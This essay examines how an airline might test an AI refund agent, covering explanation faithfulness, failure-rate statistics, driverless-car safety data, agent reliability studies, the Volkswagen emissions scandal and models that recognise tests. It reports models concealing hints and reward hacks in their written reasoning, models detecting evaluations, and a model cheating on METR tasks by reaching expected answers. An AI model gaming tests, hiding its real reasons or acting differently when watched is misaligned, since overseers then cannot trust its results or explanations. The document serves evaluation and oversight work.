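- It should not reward imitation.
- It should not look only at behaviour, so the judge must know the system's internal rules and compare its explanations with them.
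- It should check whether the machine can learn.

The condition on imitation is easy to accept. Under it, the judge would ask whether an explanation is consistent and fits the task, rather than whether a human would have given it. If the refund agent compares a ticket with 40 fare rules in a second and lists every one that applies, the judge should not mark it down for being faster and more thorough than a clerk.

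To meet the condition on behaviour, the airline would give the judge the agent's instructions, its copy of the fare rules and a record of what the agent looked up. If the agent used an outdated rule to justify a refund, the judge could spot the mistake, which might not be clear from the conversation alone.

The demand for explanations comes from what Stacewicz and Sołoducha call the principle of limited trust, which holds that a sensible user expects some mistakes and so cares whether anyone can correct them. If an agent gives a wrong refund but states which rule it applied and the date of its copy of that rule, the airline's engineers know where to look for the error. Stacewicz and Sołoducha think such an agent should not lose all trust after the mistake, because its explanation helps prevent another wrong refund.

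They also claim that explanations give the user a strong reason to believe the system has a mechanism for monitoring its own errors. This seems doubtful for a language model, because it can write a fluent explanation of almost anything, including a decision it never made.

The conditions set no limit on failures. Stacewicz and Sołoducha say that people trust a system more when it has a better record of doing its tasks correctly, but they don't make this a condition of the test. An agent could explain itself well and learn from every correction while still paying far more improper refunds than the airline can tolerate. Stacewicz and Sołoducha also deliberately set aside legal and ethical limits on a system's goals, so the airline would need to add those as well as a limit on failures.

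### Do models give their real reasons?

The condition on explanations is useful only if the explanations are faithful, meaning that they give the actual cause of the decision. Comparing an explanation with the rule book isn't enough to check this, because the agent that refuses letters with spelling mistakes may cite a real fare rule that had no influence on its decision.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. The researchers gave them the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. The hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer and an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably caused the switch,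 so faithful working would mention the hint.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39 per cent. The researchers also trained a model in six artificial settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in five of the settings it mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

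These hints were easy to use, and a model may not need to write anything down to follow one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used harder hints in "CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite 'Unfaithfulness'" (2025). When a model could use a hint only by working through it in writing, its written reasoning nearly always showed that it had used the hint. If this holds for the refund agent, its written reasoning should be a good guide to how it calculated a partial refund on a journey with three flights, but a much poorer guide to a prejudice against bad spelling, because such a prejudice requires no calculation.

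An airline can copy the design of the Anthropic experiment. It takes 1,000 claims the agent has refused, adds a line saying the customer is a travel journalist, and runs them again. Suppose the agent now pays 40 of them and mentions the journalist in ten of those 40 explanations. The other 30 explanations probably leave out the real reason. But language models can answer the same question differently each time, so some of the 40 decisions might have changed anyway. The airline should therefore also rerun the claims without the extra line.

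This test uses only the agent's behaviour, yet it can expose a false explanation, so the judge doesn't always need the inside knowledge that Stacewicz and Sołoducha require. But the test can't prove that an explanation is complete, because it covers only the influences that somebody thought to try. For example, an agent that doesn't favour journalists may still favour customers who threaten to sue.

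The airline can also answer some questions without asking the agent. Ordinary software can record which page of rules the agent opened, which booking it changed and how much it paid. If the page was out of date, the record will show it, whatever reason the agent gives. The record won't show why the agent read an ambiguous rule one way rather than another. For that, the airline has little besides the agent's own account and experiments like the one with the journalist.

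### Learning from correction

Stacewicz and Sołoducha propose that the tester check whether a system can learn by giving it new knowledge or worked solutions and seeing whether it then performs better. Suppose the refund agent has rejected a valid death certificate because it was in Spanish, and a clerk corrects the agent. The tester then submits 50 more valid certificates in other languages, which the agent should accept, and 50 unrelated documents in the same languages, which it should reject. Without the unrelated documents, an agent that had learned to accept anything in a foreign language would also pass.

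A good test would also include false corrections, to check whether the system learns from the right people. Stacewicz and Sołoducha describe a flexible system as one that changes how it makes decisions through interaction with its user, and the refund agent's users include customers who want money. A customer who insists that the airline always pays bereavement refunds after travel is also correcting the agent, but the agent should learn from the clerk, not the customer.

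Even after a good correction in May, an agent's test results from April may no longer describe it. A change in how it reads foreign certificates might also affect how it reads foreign receipts. Aharoni and colleagues raise the same problem about their own experiment, since the parameters of language models are a "moving target".

Learning can also make explanations harder to obtain. Stacewicz and Sołoducha point out that learning often adjusts a system's parameters in ways that improve the results but show no relationship between data and decision that a person could understand. They propose that one mechanism record every change, so that the system can use the record both to learn and to explain its decisions. This would work well if each correction were a written rule, with a date and the name of the clerk who made it. But if a correction changes millions of numbers inside a neural network,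 the record can list the changes without showing what they mean.

The airline could have the agent collect corrections without acting on them, then put them all into a new version and repeat its tests before releasing it. Each set of results would then describe an agent that stays the same while customers are using it. However, known mistakes would last longer. If two customers a day send foreign certificates and the airline releases a new version every 30 days, up to 60 people could receive a wrong refusal before the correction takes effect, unless a clerk handles their claims.

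## How many successful trials does it take to show that failures are rare?

Before the airline releases a version of its refund agent, it has to decide how many test requests are enough. Its target is at most one improper refund in 10,000 requests. A thousand test requests without an improper refund would be weak evidence that the agent meets this target, because an agent with twice the permitted failure rate would also pass that test 82 per cent of the time.

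### The rule of three

Suppose every request has the same probability p of ending in an improper refund, and no request affects another. The probability that the agent makes no improper refunds is 1 − p for one request and (1 − p)^n for n requests.

The airline wants n to be so large that an agent with an unacceptable failure rate would rarely get through. Statisticians often take "rarely" to mean 5 per cent of the time, which gives the equation

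(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and when p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Therefore

n ≈ 3 ÷ p

By the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. To show that improper refunds occur in no more than one in 10,000 requests, the airline needs about 30,000 requests without one.

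The number of trials needed depends on how much confidence the airline wants. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report on self-driving cars, notes that 95 and 99 per cent are common choices, but that carmakers sometimes accept 50 per cent for components. The refund agent would need to handle about 46,000 requests without a failure for 99 per cent confidence, and about 7,000 for 50 per cent.

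The 95 per cent means that an agent whose failure rate is at or above the limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that this particular agent meets the target. To work that out, the airline would also need an estimate of how likely the agent was to meet the target, made before seeing the test results.

The test is also hard for good agents to pass. An agent that makes one improper refund in 20,000 requests, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of handling 30,000 without one. Even an agent with a tenth of the permitted rate fails about a quarter of the time.

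The airline can save work by testing only invalid requests, since valid ones can't produce an improper refund. It needs to test 3,000 if a tenth of all requests are invalid, but 15,000 if half are, because the target then allows fewer mistakes per invalid request.

### What one failure costs

Suppose the agent makes one improper refund during the test. It may still meet the target, but the airline needs more trials to show it. The chance of at most one failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1). Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives the number of trials needed. The same method works for more failures.

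| Improper refunds in the test | Requests needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

The airline should choose a row before the test starts. If it plans for 30,000 requests and extends the test to 47,400 only when the agent fails once, an agent whose failure rate is right at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5 to nearly 8 per cent.

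These numbers also assume that nobody repairs the agent during the test. Engineers will want to fix whatever caused the improper refund, but a fix can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that nobody can put a limit on the harm a bad fix might do. In their view, the only way to gain confidence in the repaired program is to run it for a long time without a failure, so the airline has to restart its count of successful trials from zero after a fix.

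Repairs also improve reliability less and less as testing continues. In tests of a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later repairs tend to remove faults that contribute little to the failure rate.

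### Rates too low to test

The airline wants wrongful cancellations to be far rarer than improper refunds. If it sets the limit at one in a million, it needs three million requests without a wrongful cancellation, or about four years of its ordinary traffic.

Aircraft engineers face a much harder version of this problem. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure.

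Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to observe a rare failure. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, engineers would have to run a single copy for over a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

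Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different route. If an observer has no opinion about a system beforehand and then sees it run for a time T without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

T ÷ (T + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. If the refund agent handles 30,000 requests without a failure, it has a 94 per cent chance of handling the next day's 2,000 without one, but only an even chance for the next 30,000.

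Engineers can avoid this problem with some systems by testing them much faster than anyone uses them. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could demonstrate the same extreme reliability. They add that such systems are rare among those that control things in real time. A flight control system, for example, receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it usually takes about as long as flying with it.

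The refund agent is fairly easy to run through many trials, because many copies of it can work through old requests at once. The slow part is checking whether each decision was right. If a clerk needs three minutes to check a request, 30,000 requests take 1,500 hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests possible for software in general, but that the result is only as good as the simulation and the method of marking the answers. They also reject the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, that other writers have attributed to them. How low a failure rate engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing they can do.

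### What driverless cars have shown

Kalra and Paddock applied the rule of three to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

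Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far more driving. If their death rate were 20 per cent lower, a company would need to drive them about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating it. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to assess injury rates. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than the reported rate for human drivers.

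When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. The project later became Waymo, which reports on its safety page about 271 million miles with no human driver, up to June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo says its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (55 fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas.

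These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes and that Waymo's cars had about three. Chance can't explain a difference that large. At 95 per cent confidence, the long-run average for Waymo's cars could be as high as about eight, which would still be 87 per cent below the human figure. If Waymo's comparison is fair, the data are strong evidence that its cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers in these places.

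The company made most of this comparison itself, however. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports a peer-reviewed study that found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries, but the study covered 56 million miles, about a fifth of the present total. The figure for human drivers is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25 per cent of injuries and 60 per cent of crashes go unreported, and the rate of deaths on American roads fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

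The data provide much less evidence about deaths. The 95 per cent figure combines deaths with serious injuries. Waymo's total is close to the threshold of 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only if nobody has died. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance. After a single death, Waymo would need 435 million miles rather than 275 million to show that it matches them.

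The national rate also doesn't match Waymo's driving well. It includes rural roads and motorcycles, while Waymo says its own human benchmarks cover surface streets. A fair comparison of deaths would need the human rate on the same streets, and the required distance would change with that rate.

Waymo's fleet would have to keep driving for about 50 years, at the four million miles a week the company reported in an earlier update, to prove a 20 per cent reduction in deaths. A growing fleet would get there sooner, and a larger reduction would take fewer miles to show. But the present figures can't establish how safe the cars would be in a city with heavy snow. They also combine every version of the software, so they can't show that the latest one is as good as the average.

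### What the calculation takes for granted

The rule of three requires test cases drawn at random from real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that engineers cannot calculate it from tests in a different one. The mix of test requests should also match the mix in real use, which haphazard picking does not ensure. If 5 per cent of real requests concern group bookings, about 5 per cent of the test requests should too.

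AI agents make this harder because people write to them differently. Once the airline's customers know that a language model reads their letters, some will add sentences meant to manipulate it. The old requests were written to clerks, so no sample of them will include such sentences. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use.

The calculation also requires independent trials. Suppose staff write 300 requests and have a language model reword each one 100 times. They have 30,000 requests, but if the agent treats all versions of a request alike, they have only 300 independent trials. A run with no failures would show only that the failure rate is below one in 100, rather than below one in 10,000.

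Real failures often come in clusters. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 occasions between 2017 and 2019 when self-driving cars being tested in California left autonomous mode. If these events were independent, the monthly counts would vary around the trend by a predictable amount. The variance was about twice that amount for Waymo's cars and about three times for Pony AI's. Waymo's cars had seemed to be improving slightly, but once Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra variation, they could no longer distinguish the improvement from chance.

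The refund agent is likely to fail in clusters too, because it applies the same misunderstanding to every request of the same kind. It might handle 30,000 requests perfectly in a quiet month and then get hundreds wrong in the week after a storm, when passengers ask about a rule that hardly anyone had used before.

Someone must also notice every failure. If the clerks who check the test catch only half of the improper refunds, 30,000 requests with no detected failures support a limit of only one in 5,000. A language model's mistakes are hard to spot because its wrong answers are often as fluent as its right ones. The airline could save time by having another language model do the checking, but both models may misread the same letter in the same way.

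Finally, the system must stay the same. Pan and colleagues write that a claim about reliability needs results for the exact configuration in use, and that a change to the model, its instructions or its tools can invalidate earlier results. They recommend recording each change and retesting the parts it affects.

With ordinary software, engineers can often tell which parts a change could affect. With a language model, a change meant for one kind of document can affect others, so the airline has little basis for testing only part of the model. The airline may not control the changes, since a supplier can update or withdraw a model.

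Suppose the airline releases a new version every 30 days. At 2,000 requests a day, live use would take at least 15 days, half the version's life, to produce 30,000 clean requests. The airline therefore has to do most of its testing before each release.

Rerunning the same 30,000 requests takes little effort because the clerks have already worked out the right answers, and it is a good way to check whether old mistakes have come back. But if engineers keep adjusting the agent until it passes those requests, a run without failures may show only that it handles those particular requests well. To measure the failure rate, the airline needs a random sample of requests that nobody used while improving the agent.

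### Starting with some evidence

The airline could run fewer trials if it already had good reason to think the agent rarely fails. Bayesian inference combines such evidence with test results. It begins with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test. Littlewood and Strigini show how strong the prior must be for extreme claims. Someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only 1,000 hours, must more or less believe in that even chance before testing.

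Few people can justify a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed, requires much less. The assessor might state only a 95 per cent probability that the system has no faults, and the method then makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that statement.

In a simple version, a system without faults never fails, and a system with faults fails on each trial with an unknown probability p. After n clean trials, the chance of another m clean trials is

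(0.95 + 0.05 × (1 − p)^(n+m)) ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 × (1 − p)^n)

The assessor uses whichever value of p makes this chance lowest. The table compares the results with those for an observer who starts with no opinion.

| Further trials without a failure | Starting with no opinion | Starting 95% confident of no faults |
|---|---|---|
| As many as in the test | 50% | at least 98% |
| Ten times as many | 9% | at least 96% |

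This fits the rule of thumb in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). They write that if you start with 95 per cent confidence, n hours without failure make another 10n hours without failure likely.

Most of the 96 per cent comes from the prior, though. Before any test, an assessor who is 95 per cent confident that the system has no faults already gives it at least a 95 per cent chance of never failing. The test reduces the remaining doubt about the next 10n trials from 5 per cent to just under 4. If the assessor had no good reason for the initial 95 per cent, the 96 per cent isn't justified either.

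Bloomfield and Rushby also explain how engineers can build up evidence in stages. An aircraft system may have to run for a billion hours over the life of the fleet, but only for about 100,000 in its first year, when few aircraft have it. With the prior above, a test of 10,000 hours is enough for that year, and the experience gained during the year supports the next. They report that Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, criticises this approach when it depends only on tests and accumulated experience, because without strong evidence beforehand the first passengers take part in the test.

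That evidence has to come from outside the test. For conventional software, engineers present it in a safety case, which includes an analysis of what could go wrong and checks that the design and the finished program deal with it. A developer's past record can also contribute, but it builds confidence slowly. If a method has produced a successful system in all n attempts, and the assessor had no prior opinion of it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Reaching 95 per cent takes 18 successes in a row, and the estimate applies only if the new project closely resembles the old ones.

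Even good engineering practice has a weaker record than one might expect. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collects figures on how often properties that engineers have "proved" turn out to be false.

This method is a poor fit for AI models. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can't currently understand a machine-learning system well enough to be confident that it has no faults, because its developers arrive at its behaviour by experiment and can't follow its inner workings in detail. A language model that reads thousands of customers' letters will almost certainly misread some, so a 95 per cent prior probability that it has no faults would be far too high.

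The airline can still use prior evidence if the language model only reads the letters and an ordinary program applies the fare rules. Engineers can inspect the program, so it may need only a modest number of trials. The model's reading needs the full number, with a fresh sample each time the model changes.

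## Do test results tell us how the system will behave in use?

After enough trials, the airline knows roughly how often its refund agent fails on average. It still doesn't know whether the agent always fails on certain kinds of request or occasionally fails on any kind. It also doesn't know whether the agent will handle real customers' requests the way it handled the test requests.

### Two agents that both score 90 per cent

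Suppose two agents each get 90 per cent of test requests right. The first has a 90 per cent chance of success on every request. The second misunderstands group bookings, which make up a tenth of the requests, so it always gets those wrong and the rest right. We can't tell the agents apart by running each request once.

A test that repeats each request can tell the two agents apart. The chance that the first agent gets a given request right eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. For the second agent, the chance is 100 per cent on most requests and zero on group bookings, which averages 90 per cent. Researchers write the chance that all k attempts succeed as pass^k. A different measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and it gives an erratic agent a high score. Over eight attempts, the first agent scores almost 100 per cent and the second still scores 90. Pass@k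 may matter to a programmer who can check eight drafts and keep the best one, but it is less relevant to an airline customer, who gets one answer.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the same difference with a score they call outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the consistency for that task:

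1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

An agent's score is the mean over all tasks. The first agent scores 0.8², or 0.64. The second scores 1, because always failing a task counts as equally consistent with always completing it. An agent that failed everything would also score 1, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

The airline would usually prefer the second agent, because once somebody notices the pattern, the airline can send group bookings to a clerk. Until then, every group gets a wrong answer, and asking again doesn't help. If the first agent pays invalid claims at random one time in ten, however, someone who submits the same invalid claim eight times has a 57 per cent chance of getting paid at least once.

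Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a refund agent that receives the same request under the same policy five times. It approves the refund three times and refuses it twice. Its consistency on that request is 0.04, and customers in identical circumstances get different answers.

### Fifteen models under repeated testing

Rabanser and colleagues borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and worked out how to measure each for AI agents.

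| Dimension | What it asks | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | They ran every task five times and compared results, actions and costs |
| Robustness | Does it cope with changes that shouldn't matter? | They reworded instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its success? | They asked it after each task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 |
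| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | They had a language model read the records and grade violations |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first set was 165 questions drawn from GAIA that require web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The second was from the airline part of τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. An earlier check had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used the other 26.

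Outcome consistency was low for all the models, meaning that an agent that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. The researchers had turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output wherever the supplier allowed it, so some of the variation came from sources such as rounding and the load on the servers. Using only five runs also makes an agent look slightly more consistent than it is. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0 for consistency on a task, but with five runs its average score is 0.2.

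Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but perform them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs differ more. Part of the explanation may also be that a weak model that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score on it.

To test the effect of rewording, the researchers had a language model write five versions of each instruction, with the typos, abbreviations and fragments of real messages. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several did much worse on GAIA. The researchers think rewording affects agents less on the airline tasks because those tasks allow few valid actions. In an open-ended search, a slightly different reading of the question can lead the agent to take different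 steps.

Nearly all the models coped well with faulty tools, though the test seems to have been gentle. The researchers gave each tool call a 20 per cent chance of a fault, but in their published procedure the software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 per cent chance of recovery. If the test ran as published, only about 2 per cent of calls left the agent with a failure to handle.

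Recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, are noticeably better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matches how often they succeed. On the airline tasks, however, every model was still severely overconfident, and the newer Claude models had improved only modestly.

A well-calibrated agent may also be unable to tell its successes from its failures. If it gets 70 per cent of requests right and reports 70 per cent confidence every time, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a clerk can't use it to decide which requests to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models were somewhat better at telling successes from failures on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent were worse. Even on the airline tasks, for most models, checking the least confident answers first would have worked no better than checking at random.

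The safety results were more encouraging. Recent models broke the rules much less often, and most of their violations were of low or moderate severity. But the most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund, the mistake that matters most to an airline with a refund agent.

Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness and predictability into one score, and left safety out so that good average behaviour could not hide rare but serious harm. Over the two years of releases, the combined score rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

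### How far these results go

Rabanser and colleagues list several limitations. They used two sets of tasks, with one way of connecting the models to tools for each, and a different set-up could change the results. A language model judged the violations and may have made mistakes. The choice of measures was partly subjective. Turning off randomness may have made the models look more reliable than they would be in products that keep it on for accuracy. The study didn't cover deliberate attacks.

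The study also has few airline tasks. By the rule of three, even a perfect result on 26 independent tasks would show only that an agent's failure rate is below about 11 per cent, and the repeated runs don't count as extra tasks. The study is better evidence of how models compare and which weaknesses to look for than of how often a particular airline's agent would fail.

A more basic objection is that separate measures of reliability will become redundant as models improve, because an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks. When accuracy is less than perfect, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

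For outcome consistency, the objection becomes strong well before accuracy is perfect. If an agent's average success rate is a, its consistency is at least (2a − 1)². At 50 per cent accuracy the score can be anywhere between 0 and 1, but at 99 per cent it must be between 0.96 and 1, so it adds little information. The objection is much weaker for the severity of failures. An agent that gets 99 per cent of 2,000 daily requests right gets 20 wrong, and its accuracy is the same whether 20 customers had to send a document twice or 20 lost their flights home.

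### The Volkswagen emissions tests

All these measures assume that the agent behaves in a test as it would in use. Car regulators made the same assumption about diesel engines, and Volkswagen exploited it by installing software that detected emissions tests and fully applied the emissions controls only during them.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on motorways, city streets and mountain roads in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and another 5 to 20 times. Yet both met the standard when technicians ran them through the official driving cycle in a laboratory. A check of the cars' computers beforehand had found no fault codes.

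WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens. The results led the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California's air regulator, CARB, to investigate, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. In September 2015, after the regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that its cars contained software that detected official emissions tests. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned emissions controls fully on only during a test, and in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 of these vehicles in the United States, and in 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three charges and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

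The researchers found the problem by measuring the same cars under different conditions. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed the software.

A gap between laboratory and road emissions doesn't prove cheating, however. The third car in the study met the standard on most routes but exceeded it about ten times over on hilly rural roads. The steep roads could explain that even if the car had no software to detect tests. Regulators had to investigate to establish why the Volkswagens behaved differently.

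### Can language models recognise a test?

Volkswagen's software detected tests because the company designed it to. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models in real use, and asked each of the 12 up to five questions about every record, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. Given one record of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

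Some of this ability may reflect the choice of records. Six models judged their own and one another's conversations with users, and all six rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Li and colleagues calculated that which model wrote a conversation explained about 11 per cent of the variation in the scores on real conversations, and they adjusted their results to reduce this effect.

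A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested when no one asks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore measures separately how often models mention being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues cite two findings of this kind. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of its runs in one set of tests. Anthropic reported that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

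A model can also recognise a test without any sign of it in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that, in all of them, test prompts could be separated from real ones using the models' internal activity alone. This shows that the models represented some difference between the two kinds of prompt, though not necessarily that they used it.

The airline needs to know whether the difference changes what the agent does. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a review, notes that how well a model detects a test and how much it changes its behaviour as a result can vary partly independently. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which strengthening or suppressing the internal signals associated with recognising a test changed the models' safety-related behaviour. This is stronger evidence than a model's remarks about being tested, because the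 researchers changed the signals and observed the effect.

A model that suspects it is being tested may follow the rules more carefully because it expects to be graded, or break them because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. So if an airline's agent cancels an obviously invented passenger's ticket in a test, the airline can't be sure the agent would do the same to a real passenger, but it would be unwise to dismiss the result.

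### Three scores for one model

Recognising a test can also help a model score well without doing the work, and the result may then depend on how the testers treat cheating. METR (2026) had this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a model's 50 per cent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

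METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In some cases the model obtained information about the expected answers that it was not supposed to see. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
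|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as failures may underrate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do, and puts the result beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Leaving them out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

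The same problem could arise on a smaller scale with the refund agent. Suppose it gets 900 of 1,000 test requests right, but in 100 of those cases it found the correct decision in a file the testers had left accessible. Its score is 80 per cent if those cases count as failures, 90 per cent if they count as successes and 89 per cent if the airline leaves them out. The agent will not have such a file in use, so its success rate on similar requests could be anywhere from 80 to 90 per cent. The best remedy is to remove the file and run those 100 requests again.

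METR believes that the wording of the tasks and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate it measured may partly reflect its own set-up. It is somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that people would notice worse behaviour too. But METR warns that if a later model cheats much less, it may have become more honest or only better at avoiding detection.

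OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and didn't change its conclusions as a result, but also says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Making tests more like real use

After the Volkswagen case, the EPA added to its standard tests. In *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, Bunker (2015) told carmakers to expect extra tests under any driving conditions that a car might reasonably meet in normal use. He didn't specify the conditions, so carmakers could no longer prepare for one known routine. The simplest way to pass was to build a car that met the standard in normal driving.

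The airline can do something similar by mixing invented requests into the agent's ordinary queue, varying their timing and wording. The invented customers need plausible bookings, and the agent should use the same tools as it does for real customers. Separate software, which the agent can't see, should stop any payment or cancellation on these requests before it takes effect. The airline should keep writing new requests, since the agent might learn to recognise a fixed set.

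A test in which every request looks ordinary would be unrealistic, because real customers sometimes write very strange letters. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* distinguishes suspicion caused by the task itself from suspicion caused by the test environment. If an odd claim makes the agent suspect a test, the same claim from a real customer would too, so the test would still represent real use. But a database with only three passengers exists only in the test, so the airline should fix that first.

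A developer can check whether its tests seem artificial by comparing how often a model mentions being tested during tests and in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports this comparison for the language model Beam. Beam mentioned being tested about as often in the safety tests as in ordinary use, except in tests of attempts to talk it out of its safety rules. The report warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a difference is a useful warning sign, but similar rates are only weak evidence that the tests seem realistic.

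A more direct method is to compare what the agent does in tests with what it does in use. To calculate a failure rate, the airline needs to count requests as well as mistakes, but Pan and colleagues note that organisations rarely record how much an AI system has been used. Someone also has to check a random sample of the agent's decisions, because customers rarely complain about refunds they weren't entitled to.

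Suppose the agent made two improper refunds in 20,000 test requests, and clerks then found 14 in a random sample of 20,000 requests from the first month of use. If the true rates were equal and the mistakes independent, at least 14 of the 16 would come from real use only about once in 500 such comparisons. The airline should conclude that the agent does worse in use. The agent may behave differently when it recognises a test, or the test may have lacked the kinds of request that lead to improper refunds.

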